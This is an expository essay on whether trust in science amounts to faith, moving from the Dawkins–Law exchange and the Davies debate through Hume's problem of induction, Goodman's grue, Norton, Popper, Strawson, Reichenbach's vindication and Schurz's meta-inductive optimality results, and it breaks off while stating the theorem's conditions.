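# Is relying on science a form of faith? What "it works" can and cannot justify

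## The claim that science works and the charge that it is a faith

People who rely on science commonly defend it by its results: aircraft fly, medicines cure, and eclipses occur when predicted. Critics reply that this defence assumes what it should prove, and some conclude that trust in science is a kind of faith. A short version of this dispute took place at the Sheldonian Theatre in Oxford on 15 February 2013, during a conversation between the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Stephen Law. According to the notice reproduced in the blog post *How to Justify the Scientific Method* (2013), the event dealt with issues of importance to humanists and atheists.

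Open Culture's *Richard Dawkins on Why We Should Believe in Science* has the full exchange. An audience member pointed out that both speakers thought a person may hold a belief if evidence or a logical argument supports it. But that rule is itself a belief. The questioner wanted to know what would count as evidence for it, if it needs any. Such evidence will persuade only people who already accept the rule. If the rule needs no evidence, it is an exception to itself, and somebody has to justify choosing it without appealing to it.

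Dawkins restated the question as how we justify that science would give us the truth. He answered, "It works. Planes fly, cars drive, computers compute." He added that medicine based on science cures people and rockets based on science reach the moon. He ended with "It works … bitches", which Lynch, in *Richard Dawkins Justifies His Belief in Science*, took as a reference to a 2006 xkcd web comic.

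The questioner had asked why evidence should count, and Dawkins responded with more evidence. That looks circular, a problem David Hume made famous in the eighteenth century. Dawkins also shifted the subject slightly, from the standard of evidence to the truth of what science delivers. Everything on his list is a machine or a treatment, which may work well or badly but is not true or false. Still, his reply has some force, because nobody who designs aircraft by another method has a comparable record, and that is useful to know when deciding which aircraft to trust.

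*Empirical success* is a theory's record of correct predictions and working applications. For example, a harbour's tide table gives the time of high water months ahead, and anyone with a watch can check it from the quay. *Induction* is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general law. A skipper who plans next Tuesday's sailing by the table because it has been right all year is making an induction. Dawkins listed empirical successes, and anyone who boards a plane tomorrow because of them is making an induction from his list.

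### Faith in the laws of nature

In *Taking Science on Faith*, an article for *The New York Times*, the physicist Paul Davies (2007) argued that science also rests on faith. He rejected the usual contrast between science, which has testable hypotheses, and religion, which has belief without evidence. All science, he argued, assumes that nature is orderly. Physicists who probe deeper into the atom expect to find more mathematical order there. They also have to believe that the laws of physics will keep holding, so that heat will not start flowing from cold to hot tomorrow. The general form of this second belief is the *uniformity principle*, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

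Davies also complained that nobody can explain where the laws of physics come from. Some colleagues told him that this was not a scientific question. The favourite answer was that the laws just are what they are, which Davies found "deeply anti-rational" because scientists look for reasons everywhere else. He did not think it helped to suppose that our universe is one of a vast number with different laws (a multiverse) and happens to suit life. Some mechanism would have to produce the universes and fix the laws in each, and it would need laws of its own. He concluded that science and monotheistic religion both rest on belief in something unexplained outside the universe. Until physicists have a testable theory of the laws, he wrote, science's claim to be free of faith is "manifestly bogus".

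These are different complaints, and the philosopher A. C. Grayling (2007) pointed out in *No, science does not 'rest on faith'* that Davies moves between them. Davies first uses "faith" to mean the assumption that nature is orderly, but soon uses it to mean belief in something beyond the universe. A physicist can expect the speed of light to stay the same without having any view about why it has that value.

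Edge, a website where scientists publish essays, carried replies from ten people. In *Turtles Much of the Way Down*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2007) addressed the lack of an explanation for the laws of physics. He argued that a "why" question has a sensible answer when its subject belongs to a larger system of causes, as when a car won't start because the battery is dead. The universe belongs to nothing larger, he argued, so explanations end at the fundamental laws. Carroll called this a simple hypothesis that fits all the data and put the burden of proof on anyone with an alternative. He added that physicists should not decide in advance that the laws must have an explanation. This is a good answer to the demand for an explanation, but it does little to justify the belief that the laws will still hold tomorrow.

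Jerry Coyne, a biologist at the University of Chicago, did address that belief. In his Edge reply, which the Christian organisation Reasons to Believe quoted in *Do Both Science and Christianity Require Faith?* (2018), he wrote that confidence in the laws of physics is "a matter of experience", and that where physicists cannot explain the laws, they merely lack an answer. But Davies was writing about the future, and to draw conclusions about it from past experience, Coyne needs the uniformity principle, which is the belief that Davies had called faith.

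The biologist PZ Myers, another of the ten, rejected the premise. In a passage from his blog reprinted in *Taking Science on Faith – Two Views* (2007), he observed that people who study evolution constantly run into chance and disorder and carry on working. He wrote that he has "expectations and hypotheses" and is open to his predictions failing. That openness sets him apart from someone reciting a creed, but it does not get rid of the assumption either. A biologist who drops a hypothesis because its prediction failed today is assuming that today's failure bears on how the hypothesis will do next time.

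Much of the dispute was over the meaning of "faith". The physicist Bob Park, whose reply to Davies was reprinted by Appell (2007) in *More on Faith*, found two senses in the *Concise Oxford*: complete trust or confidence, and strong religious belief based on spiritual conviction rather than proof. Park overstated the difference when he called them exact opposites, since someone can be very confident of a belief without having any proof of it. But he was right that Davies needed to keep the two senses apart. When Davies wrote of physicists' expectation of order that "so far this faith has been justified", he meant confidence supported by past success, but his closing verdict requires "faith" to mean belief without proof. Carroll doubted that any useful definition of the word makes both science and religion depend on faith. Philosophers have since tried several, but the two dictionary senses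 are enough to show where Davies's argument goes wrong.

### Faith in an institution and in its experts

In *How to Defend Society Against Science*, the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend (1975) was more interested in the standing of science in society than in physicists' assumptions. The article began as a talk at Sussex University, where he told students and staff that he had first called science a religion because he was short of money and wanted to be provocative, and had then discovered excellent reasons for saying it. He complained that schools teach scientific facts to small children just as they taught religious facts a century earlier, and that the public receives a scientist's judgement with the reverence it once kept for bishops. Science had helped to free people from dogma in the seventeenth century, but he thought a liberating doctrine can later become oppressive.

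He divided the defence of science by its success into two claims: that scientists have found the right method, and that their results prove it. He argued against the first claim that no set of rules fits what successful scientists have done. He answered the second by arguing that results favour science only if nothing else has ever produced any and scientists got theirs without outside help. He said that Copernicus took his idea from an ancient Pythagorean, and that medicine owes a good deal to midwives and witches.

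The point about borrowing is fair as history but weaker as an argument against science, because where an idea came from is separate from how people found out it was right. Chinese researchers in the 1970s extracted the malaria drug artemisinin from a plant that traditional healers had long used, but it took trials to show that the drug cures malaria. Feyerabend weakened his case further by counting telepathy and telekinesis among the phenomena that science suppresses.

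However, some of what Feyerabend wanted cannot be refuted by any list of scientific successes. He held that even if scientists had found the truth, people might reasonably care more about freedom of thought. He called for a formal separation of state and science, with elected bodies of mainly lay people making the decisions. According to an essay by Nima Bassiri, which The Philosopher (2026) reissued in *Your Sunday Read*, Feyerabend most disliked that only scientific knowledge may check scientific knowledge. Lay people are free to object, but only on terms that scientific institutions have set, which brings the Oxford questioner's logical puzzle into public life.

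Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the United States health secretary, makes a narrower but more widely heard charge. On Fox News on 8 May 2025, he said that trusting the experts is a function of totalitarianism and religion, not of science or democracy, according to Latin Times' *RFK Jr Ridiculed for Condemning Trust in Experts* (2025). He repeated the line to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and added that citizens have an obligation to do their own research. By September 2026, he was declaring the age of "trust the experts" over, according to *HHS Sec. Kennedy Touts AI at the 2026 MAHA Summit* (O'Connell, 2026), which covered his appearance at a meeting of his Make America Healthy Again movement.

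In a CNN interview transcribed in Mediaite's *‘Those Were Trump’s Doctors!’*, Kennedy urged people to "trust the science" and promised that the science would be replicable. He objects to taking somebody's word for it, but he does not call science a faith. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd (2025) answered in *Must Democratic Citizens Think for Themselves?* that scientists take each other's word all the time, because research would stop if everyone had to redo earlier work. A citizen who does her own research on a virus will also be reading other people's work.

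In Katie Couric Media's *Don't Trust the Experts?*, Jessica Knurick, a dietitian with a doctorate in nutrition science, responded to a later version of the line that Kennedy delivered at the Heritage Foundation. She accused him of conflating individual experts, who may be biased or wrong, with scientific consensus, which she describes as the weight of evidence from many independent groups. The distinction is good and gives people a reason to prefer some experts to others, but they still have to rely on testimony. Most people learn what the consensus is from someone else, and a parent who follows Kennedy's advice and looks up the replicable studies is relying on the people who ran them.

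### What people rely on, and what "works" means

Someone who takes an antibiotic relies on her doctor's word that she has a bacterial infection and that this drug treats it. She also relies on the accepted theory that bacteria cause the illness and the drug kills them or stops them multiplying. And she relies on induction, because researchers tested the drug on other people and the doctor infers from their results how it will affect her. Any of these can fail without the others failing. A careless doctor may prescribe the wrong drug even though the theory of infection is sound. Researchers may also give up a theory, normally by induction from new observations.

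Complaints about faith often mix these up. In *Do scientists have “faith” in science?*, Coyne (2011) collected four that he had met. Three concern assumptions behind science as a whole: that only matter and energy exist, that the senses put us in touch with an external world, and that observation and mathematics can make that world comprehensible. The fourth concerns a single theory, that life arose from non-living matter, whose details are still unsettled. Those details could stay unsettled even if induction were proved reliable, and they are no reason to distrust induction. Coyne again answered the three general complaints with experience of what works, and he added that natural selection favours an ability to perceive reality. This addition uses natural selection to support trust in the senses, but biologists relied on their senses to gather the evidence for natural selection.

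| What a person relies on | Who has called it a faith, or like one | What a good record would consist of |
|---|---|---|
| The inductive method | Davies, on the belief that laws will keep holding | Inferences to new cases that came out right, more often than rival ways of forecasting |
| Accepted theories | The people Coyne answers, on the origin of life | Correct predictions and working applications |
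| The word of experts | Kennedy; Feyerabend, on deference to scientists | Past statements that proved right when others could check them |

"Works" is just as loose. Astronomers can predict eclipses but not control them. Engineers control things, as in most of Dawkins's examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts, so a treatment can work long before anyone can explain it. Geologists can explain why most earthquakes occur along the edges of the earth's plates, but they cannot predict the day of the next one. Cures also need a kind of evidence that aircraft do not. Anyone can see that a plane flies, but many patients get better on their own, so a doctor can tell whether a drug worked only by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not.

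The argument from success also depends on what it is meant to justify. A passenger has good reason to board a plane if flying is better than the other ways of getting there, whatever she thinks of aerodynamics. If she expects next year's planes to fly as well as this year's, she is making an induction from past flights. If she believes that the theory of how wings work is true, she goes further still, because false theories can give correct predictions. For example, sailors still navigate successfully by the stars using calculations that treat the sky as a sphere turning around the earth.

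Dawkins spoke of truth, so he needs to justify more than people's decision to board the plane. He needs something like *scientific realism*, the view that our best-tested theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. For example, anyone can check that a microwave oven heats soup. Physicists add that an oscillating electric field pushes the water molecules to and fro, and a realist believes that the field really exists. Someone else could use the same oven every day, never doubt that it will work, and regard the field as just a useful way to do calculations.

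## Logical arguments: whether past success can justify induction

Any argument from past success, including Coyne's appeal to experience, relies on the uniformity principle. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume asked what reason anyone has to accept it. He wrote that we can see the colour of a loaf of bread and feel its weight, but we cannot find out by our senses or by reason which of its qualities make it nourish a human body. We still eat the next similar loaf without hesitation, because earlier loaves nourished us. Hume did not object to this, but he wanted to see the reasoning that leads from "bread like this has nourished me" to "this bread will nourish me".

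### Hume's dilemma

The uniformity principle would connect the two statements. If unobserved cases resemble observed ones, the loaf on the table will do what earlier loaves did. So Hume looked for an argument for the principle, which he thought must draw either on reason alone or on experience.

Hume held that whatever people prove by reason alone, as in mathematics, cannot be denied without contradiction. For example, nobody can consistently deny that three times five is half of thirty. But we can suppose without contradiction that nature changes. Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks just like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. We can just as consistently describe a loaf that looks right but poisons whoever eats it, so no proof from reason alone can rule it out.

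The remaining option is to argue from experience that nature has been uniform so far, so perhaps it will stay uniform. This is another induction, so anyone who makes it already assumes the uniformity principle, which Hume called "evidently going in a circle".

Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* describes an attempt by David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster to justify induction by arguing that a long regularity needs an explanation. If a coin keeps landing heads, it is sensible to conclude that it is biased. Similarly, if bread has always nourished people, the best explanation is a law of nature, which will cover the next loaf too. But a law that held only until today would fit the past equally well. Foster replied that such a law would be more mysterious than one without a time limit. He may be right, but a sceptic can still ask why we should expect the less mysterious law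 to be the true one.

Hume thought that habit, not reasoning, leads us to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us as past loaves did. He also thought that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Later readers have usually taken him to show that induction is unjustified, but that conclusion also requires the premise that an inference is justified only if an argument supports it. Scholars disagree about whether he held that premise. Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, points out that "sceptic" can mean many things, so whether Hume was one has no simple answer. Hume did hope that his doubts would help destroy "implicit faith and security", by which he meant the confidence people had before they asked what supports their inferences from experience. He considered such faith the bane of free enquiry.

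According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost no one before the twentieth century thought that Hume had found a problem with induction. C. D. Broad helped change that in a 1926 address at Cambridge, where he called the problem a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic.

### "It works" as an argument

When Dawkins answered that planes fly and computers compute, he was arguing from experience. Written out in full, his argument is:

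- **Premise:** Most of the inductive inferences that people have checked had true conclusions.
- **Conclusion:** Most inductive inferences have true conclusions, including those that nobody has checked yet.

Every safe flight slightly strengthens the premise that induction has worked so far. But the step from inferences we have checked to ones we haven't is itself an induction, so Dawkins's argument is circular in the way Hume described.

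Whether that ruins the argument depends on the kind of circularity. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is already among its premises. For example, someone who doubts a man's honesty learns nothing from being told that he is honest because he never lies. "It works" avoids this problem, because a person can accept that past inductions came out right and still wonder whether future ones will. It is *rule-circular*, meaning that it uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable.

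The philosopher James Van Cleve argued in 1984 that this second sort of circle can be harmless. He held that a reliable method can give people justified beliefs even if they don't know whether it is reliable. A small child, for example, recognises her mother's face without knowing how often people mistake faces. In the same way, if induction is reliable, someone who applies it to the record of past inductions can end up with a justified belief that it is reliable. This conclusion depends on induction actually being reliable. In a world where induction was about to start failing, people could reason in exactly the same way and be wrong.

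Papineau (1993), in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, similarly argued that people want knowledge because they want to avoid error, and that for this they need methods that generally produce true beliefs, not methods that could not possibly fail. So the logical possibility that the next loaf is poisonous is not a serious objection to induction. But Papineau did not think defenders of induction could simply assume that it is reliable. They should support that claim if asked, and the obvious way to find out whether it is reliable is to look at how past inductions turned out.

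Induction has a mixed record, as Papineau admitted. He mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expected the farmer to feed it every day until the farmer wrung its neck. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks the record is worse than that. Van Cleve's premise was that most of his past inductions from true premises had reached true conclusions. Norton replies in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that people are naturally poor at induction. They see patterns where there are none, and they credit a chance recovery to whatever remedy they had just tried. Scientists use controlled trials and statistics largely to correct such mistakes. This objection weakens Van Cleve's argument more than Dawkins's, because Dawkins's examples come from people who had learned to correct these mistakes.

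Another objection is that the method makes knowledge too easy to acquire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* raises it against accounts that let people learn that a source is reliable from the source itself, without any prior knowledge of its reliability. Suppose a woman tests a bathroom scale by reading her weight from it every morning and noting that the scale shows that weight. After a month she has a perfect record, but it is worthless because she has only compared the scale with itself. The record of induction is better than hers because people check forecasts by observation, as the skipper did when he checked the tide table by looking at the water. Only the step from that record to the future is circular, but that is the step Hume asked about.

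### The man who expects the opposite

The philosopher Wesley Salmon tested whether a rule-circular argument has any value by imagining someone who follows the rule of *counter-induction*: when most cases so far have gone one way, expect that most cases do not go that way. Suppose a ferry has left at eight o'clock on each of the last hundred mornings. The counter-inductivist expects it to leave at some other time tomorrow. He has expected this every day and has been wrong each time.

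His friends point out that his rule keeps failing. He agrees, but replies that since it has usually failed so far, by that same rule he should expect it to succeed from now on. He has used counter-induction to support counter-induction, just as Dawkins used induction to support induction. If an argument of this form is enough to justify a rule, it justifies both induction and counter-induction, which give opposite advice about the ferry.

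Papineau accepted that the counter-inductivist can argue like this, and that nobody could use the inductive argument to talk him out of it. But he denied that this matters, because the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It is meant only for people who already make inductions, have found nothing wrong with doing so, and want to know whether induction is reliable. They can conclude from its record that it is. Henderson describes what they gain as a consistency check on their existing beliefs.

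Judging induction by its past record is a test that induction could have failed. If most past inductions had gone wrong, people who reason inductively would have had to conclude, by their own rule, that induction is unreliable. The counter-inductivist, who expects past patterns not to continue, has a rule that supports itself only while it keeps failing. If his predictions started to succeed, he would have to expect them to fail in future. Most people would see this as a good reason to prefer induction, but he would not, because he does not regard past success as a good sign.

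Papineau therefore grants the Oxford questioner's point about who will be persuaded, but he thinks a good argument need not persuade every possible listener. He suspects philosophers demand this because they still assume that knowledge requires certainty. That seems right, but it leaves Dawkins with a much weaker argument than he appeared to offer. The check can't answer someone who asks why past success should count at all, because it works only for people who already think past success counts.

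### The tortoise who will not draw a conclusion

Deduction has a similar problem, as Lewis Carroll showed in an 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Achilles wants the tortoise to use the simplest rule of logic, which takes us from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". Put in terms of the harbour, the tortoise accepts that the tide table is right. He also accepts that if the table is right, high water is at noon. But he won't accept that high water is at noon.

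Achilles adds the premise that if the table is right, and if its being right means that high water is at noon, then high water is at noon. The tortoise accepts this and still declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, with the same result, and he could carry on for ever. The tortoise will agree to any statement of the rule, but Achilles cannot make him use the rule by adding more statements.

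Logicians have proofs that the rules of deduction never lead from truths to a falsehood, but as Papineau points out, they use deduction in those proofs. If rule-circularity disqualifies induction, it also disqualifies deduction. That would be a problem for anyone who uses Hume's dilemma against science, because the dilemma is itself a deductive argument.

Doubting induction is somewhat different from doubting deduction. Nobody can describe a world in which both of the tortoise's premises are true and high water is not at noon, but Hume easily described snow that tastes of salt. Someone who refuses to make a valid deduction seems not to have understood the premises, while someone who doubts the next loaf may have understood everything and just be very cautious. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) argues that induction is a problem only because we have cognitive limitations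 and ends. Someone who could already see every future loaf would not need to infer anything about the next one.

The tortoise story answers the common objection that science rests on a rule nobody can defend without using it, because the same is true of logic. But a counter-inductivist could defend his own rule in the same way, so the comparison gives no reason to think that induction will work.

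### Which patterns continue

All of this treats induction as a single rule, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how hard that rule is to state. The future does not resemble the past in every way. Henderson gives the example of someone who has been under forty on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect her to be under forty on the next one. People need some way to tell which patterns will continue, and the principle that the future resembles the past does not provide one.

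Goodman made the point with an invented word. Choose a future date, such as the start of 2031. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is green. Since people saw all of them before 2031, every one is also grue. So there are two inductions from the same stones:

| Generalisation | Emeralds first observed before 2031 | Emeralds first observed later |
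|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | Green | Green |
| All emeralds are grue | Green | Blue |

Both generalisations fit every emerald anyone has seen, and both extend a pattern that has had no exceptions. They differ about stones that are still in the ground, so neither requires an emerald to change colour.

It is surely right to expect green emeralds, but the date in the definition of "grue" does not explain why. Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things observed before 2031 and to green things otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define our word "green": a thing is green if it is grue and observed before 2031, or bleen and not observed before then.

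Goodman's example also raises a problem for the argument from success. A forecaster could make the same predictions as scientists until the end of 2030 and plan to predict the opposite after that. Her record today would be exactly as good as theirs, so if the record alone showed that their method works, it would show that hers works too. Everyone should prefer the scientists' method, but that requires some reason beyond the record to think it is the right one.

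Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, proposed that the further reason is always some particular fact about the subject. He compared two inferences with the same wording: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The inference about bismuth is so safe that chemistry books rely on a few measurements. The inference about wax is poor because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, whereas samples of an element generally share their physical properties.

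The good inference is therefore supported by a fact about elements, not by the general pattern "some are, so all are". Norton summed this up in the slogan "All induction is local." He thinks a principle of uniformity for the whole of nature must be either false or too vague to use, because the world is uniform only in a few respects, and people have to discover which ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine tried to rule out "grue" by saying that green things form a natural kind and grue things do not. Norton argues that scientists use their best current theories to decide what the natural kinds are, so Quine's solution also depends on what they have found out about particular subjects.

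If Norton is right, there is no universal rule of induction to justify by using that same rule, so Hume's circle seems to disappear. But the fact about elements also came from induction, and that induction must have depended on other facts. Henderson reports that philosophers who take this approach end up with an endless chain instead of a circle, and that they disagree about whether this is an improvement. Elliott Sober thought that the sceptical conclusion still more or less holds, while Samir Okasha suggested that an endless chain may be less bad than a vicious circle.

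Norton argues that the chain is harmless because following it leads only to more ordinary science. For example, physicists are certain that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, because energy is conserved. To explain why they believe that, he turns to a popular lecture that Hermann Helmholtz gave in Karlsruhe in the winter of 1862–63. Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, and found each time that when one capacity for work disappears, another takes its place. The lecture drew on years of measurements, such as James Joule's figures for how much heat a given amount of work produces. Some of the support is circular, but physicists don't find this worrying. Since Einstein showed that mass and energy are equivalent, evidence that mass is conserved has also supported the conservation of energy, and vice versa.

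Critics have doubted that facts alone can justify induction. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) argues that the main disputes between theories of induction depend on judgements about the proper standards and aims of induction. Two doctors might agree on every result of a drug trial and still disagree about whether to approve the drug, because one worries more about side effects. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton but takes seriously a challenge from Thomas Kelly, who pointed to inductions that seem rational even when the person making them knows no relevant local facts. Norton had written in his 2003 paper that the facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. That is close to Van Cleve's view of reliable methods and has the same drawback, which is that a person may be justified without being able to tell.

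Norton's account is the most useful of these replies for arguments about science in practice. On his view, the success of aircraft is evidence about lift and metal fatigue, but it doesn't support a claim about diet made in the name of science. His account does not answer a person who doubts everything at once. "Samples of an element generally share their properties" covers samples that nobody has tested, including next year's. Someone who asks why it should hold next year will not be satisfied with more facts of the same kind.

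### Doing without induction, or making it part of reason

Karl Popper agreed with Hume that induction cannot be justified, but thought that science does not need it. In his view, scientists guess at theories and then try to prove them wrong, rather than inferring them from observations. Suppose a chemist guesses that all metals sink in water. It follows that potassium will sink. She drops a piece in and it floats, so her guess is false. She has deduced this without assuming that the future resembles the past. If all science were like this, Davies would be wrong to say that scientists have faith in the uniformity of nature, because they would not be relying on it.

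Salmon raised the main objection. At any time, many unrefuted theories make conflicting predictions. "All emeralds are grue" has survived the same observations as "all emeralds are green", so deduction alone gives a jeweller no reason to prefer one to the other. It also gives an engineer no reason to choose an alloy that has passed every test over one that nobody has tried. Popper did say that some theories are better *corroborated*, meaning that they have survived harder tests. But if corroboration only describes the past, the engineer cannot use it, and if it is a reason to trust the alloy tomorrow, Popper is relying on induction after all. He explained well how scientists reject bad theories, but not why anyone should rely on the ones that remain.

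In 1952, P. F. Strawson took almost the opposite approach, arguing that using induction is part of what it means to be reasonable. A reasonable person believes things in proportion to the evidence, and the evidence for a generalisation gets stronger as people find more favourable cases in more varied circumstances. So it makes sense to ask whether a particular induction is reasonable, but not whether induction in general is. Strawson compared this to the way a court can decide whether an act was legal, but has no further law by which to decide whether the legal system as a whole is legal.

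This is the most direct reply to the Oxford questioner, who wanted evidence for the rule that beliefs need evidence. Strawson would say the rule has no higher standard to meet. Ludwig Wittgenstein had a related idea, that enquiry depends on certain principles as a door depends on its hinges.

BonJour objects that people want a justification to give them a reason to think their conclusions are likely to be true, not just the right to be called reasonable. Papineau adds that most people could be wrong to call induction rational, if rationality requires something deeper that induction lacks. In a town where everyone used "reasonable" to mean following an oracle's advice, a visitor could learn to use the word that way and still wonder whether the oracle was any good. Strawson himself allowed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a question of fact, which the meaning of a word cannot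 settle.

### A doubt that covers everyone

None of these arguments would convince a determined sceptic that induction will work tomorrow. But Hume's problem applies to everyday expectations as much as to science. A bishop who expects the cathedral steps to bear his weight makes the same kind of inference as a physicist who expects the speed of light to stay the same. If the lack of a proof makes the physicist's expectation a faith, then everyone shares that faith, and calling it one doesn't show a particular likeness between science and religion, as Davies wanted. To show that, he would need to find a belief that scientists depend on and other people could do without.

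Hume's doubt about induction applies as much to a quack remedy as to aspirin, so it cannot help a patient choose between them. To judge whether a theory is sound or a doctor is competent, she has to look at evidence about that theory or that doctor and use induction to weigh it. Someone who brings up Hume only when he dislikes a scientific result is using an argument that would equally undermine whatever he believes instead.

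Papineau notes that having no grounds for accepting that induction is reliable does not give us grounds for denying it. Dawkins can fairly say that induction passes its own test, that his critics use it every day, and that nobody has given him a reason to expect it to fail. But he cannot use "it works" to prove that it will keep working. Hans Reichenbach accepted this in the 1930s and set himself the smaller task of showing that induction is the best available means of prediction, whether or not it succeeds.

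## Mathematical results: what inductive methods are guaranteed to achieve

Reichenbach compared people who rely on induction to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else can. The doctor has good reason to operate. This kind of argument, called a *vindication*, shows that a method is the best means to an aim without showing that it will succeed. In Reichenbach's argument, the aim is to find out how often something happens in the long run.

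### The straight rule

Reichenbach's method, which philosophers call the *straight rule*, uses the frequency observed so far to estimate the long-run frequency. Suppose a harbour master writes 1 for each wet day and 0 for each dry one, and her record keeps repeating 1, 1, 0. After five days she has seen four wet ones and estimates 0.8. Her estimate is 0.7 after ten days, 0.67 after a hundred and 0.667 after a thousand. After n days her estimate is off by at most 2/(3n), so from day 67 onwards it is within 0.01 of the long-run frequency of two thirds.

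An observed frequency has a *limit* if there is a fixed value such that, for any margin of error you choose, the frequency eventually stays within that margin of the value. The harbour master uses the observed frequency as her estimate, so if there is a limit, her estimate will eventually get as close to it as she likes and stay that close. This follows from the definition of a limit, so she can prove it without the uniformity principle. But she cannot tell from her record whether there is a limit, or how long her estimate will take to get that close.

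Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, sets out the rest of Reichenbach's argument. Nature is either uniform, by which Reichenbach meant that the frequency has a limit, or it is not. If it is uniform, induction will succeed, and if it is not, no method will. So if any method will succeed, induction will.

The weak step in Reichenbach's argument is the claim that no method can succeed if the frequencies have no limit. In *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes a series of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The share of 1s is 5/7 after seven items, 1/3 after fifteen and 21/31 after thirty-one, and it never approaches a limit. Anyone who notices the doubling can still predict every item, and a clairvoyant could do the same with a series that had no pattern. In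 *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2018), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg considers this the most destructive objection to Reichenbach.

Even when there is a limit, knowing it may not help predict the next case. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one. The straight rule's estimates converge to the correct limit of one half, but a forecaster who always predicts whichever weather has been more common so far, and rain when they are tied, will be wrong every day.

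### Rules that agree only in the end

Endlessly many other rules have the same guarantee as the straight rule. To make one, take the observed frequency and add a correction that shrinks to zero, such as 3/n, or subtract one, such as 6/n. For the harbour master's record, this gives:

| Days observed | Straight rule | Add 3/n | Subtract 6/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
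| 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.661 |

All three columns end up at two thirds, but on the tenth day a skipper would get very different advice from each. For any day and any estimate, there is a correction that produces that estimate on that day and still vanishes later. So if the long-run guarantee were enough to justify an estimate, it would justify every estimate. Reichenbach knew about these rivals and preferred the straight rule for its simplicity, but his argument doesn't show that the simplest rule will give the most accurate estimate tomorrow.

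The guarantee also has no deadline. *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, a short teaching page, notes that finding the limit could take longer than the age of the universe. If the harbour's weather began with a million dry days before settling into its pattern, the harbour master would estimate the frequency of rain as zero for her whole career.

Another objection is that trying can leave people worse off. Reichenbach's doctor has nothing to lose by operating, because the patient will die otherwise. But a skipper who trusts the weather record and sails may lose his boat, when he could have stayed ashore. Reichenbach compared induction with other ways of predicting, but not with declining to bet. The objection is strongest where it is safe to wait, but often people can't avoid betting. A patient who refuses an antibiotic, for example, is betting that she will recover without it.

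BonJour, whom Shaffer quotes, objected that Reichenbach gives no reason to think that any inductive conclusion is likely to be true. BonJour is right, and Reichenbach said so too. Sterkenburg replies that a guarantee of success whenever success is possible is still about getting things right, so it is more than a practical excuse. His reply seems fair, but the table shows that Reichenbach's guarantee is too weak to support any particular forecast.

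*Formal learning theory*, which Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold began in the 1960s, is the study of which questions a method can be sure of answering eventually, and how efficiently. Suppose a jeweller knows that either all emeralds are green or those first observed after some unknown date are blue. If she expects green until she sees a blue stone, she will change her mind at most once. If she starts by expecting a switch in 2031, she may have to change her mind when that year's stones are green, and again if the switch comes in 2040. Oliver Schulte used this kind of reasoning to defend the ordinary prediction that emeralds will stay green. Unlike Reichenbach's argument, it favours a particular forecast for tomorrow, but only for someone who already knows that the colour switches at most once. Putnam also found that no prediction rule a computer can follow is best for every series, because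 each is always wrong on some series that another such rule always predicts correctly.

### Weighting forecasters by their records

Reichenbach replied that people who use induction would notice the clairvoyant's record and expect her to go on being right. He never worked this out in detail, but Schurz did, by applying induction to prediction methods instead of to the weather itself. A *meta-inductive method* weights competing prediction methods by their past success. Schurz avoids Putnam's result by comparing the meta-inductive method only with *accessible* methods, meaning those whose forecasts and records the forecaster can see.

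The mathematics comes from machine learning, the study of computer programs that learn from data. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund, Haussler and colleagues, 1997) explains it with a game about rain. Each morning, several experts give a probability of rain between 0 and 1. After hearing them, you give your own. In the evening, everyone receives a loss equal to the distance between their number and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. A forecast of 0.8 gets a loss of 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it doesn't.

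Copying whichever expert has done best so far can do worse than every expert. Suppose one expert always predicts rain, the other never does, and dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry one. Someone who copies the leader, and follows the first expert when they are tied, will be wrong every day, although each expert is right half the time. Schurz therefore recommends averaging all the forecasts, giving more weight to the experts who have done better.

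*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) describes a version in which a method's weight falls exponentially as its losses add up. Suppose that after a hundred days a weather model has a total loss of 20, an almanac has 30, and a man who always forecasts 0.5 has 50. Schurz's formula gives the model about 95% of the weight, the almanac about 5% and the man almost none. If the model now forecasts 0.9, the almanac 0.2 and the man 0.5, the meta-inductive forecast is about 0.87.

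Schurz's *optimality theorem* is that this method's average loss approaches that of the best accessible method, whatever the weather does. After n rounds with m methods, its average loss exceeds that of the best method so far by at most 1.77 × √(ln m / n), where ln is the natural logarithm. There are three conditions:

- The number of methods is finite.
- Every loss lies between 0 and 1.
- The loss from an average of two forecasts is never greater than the average of their losses.

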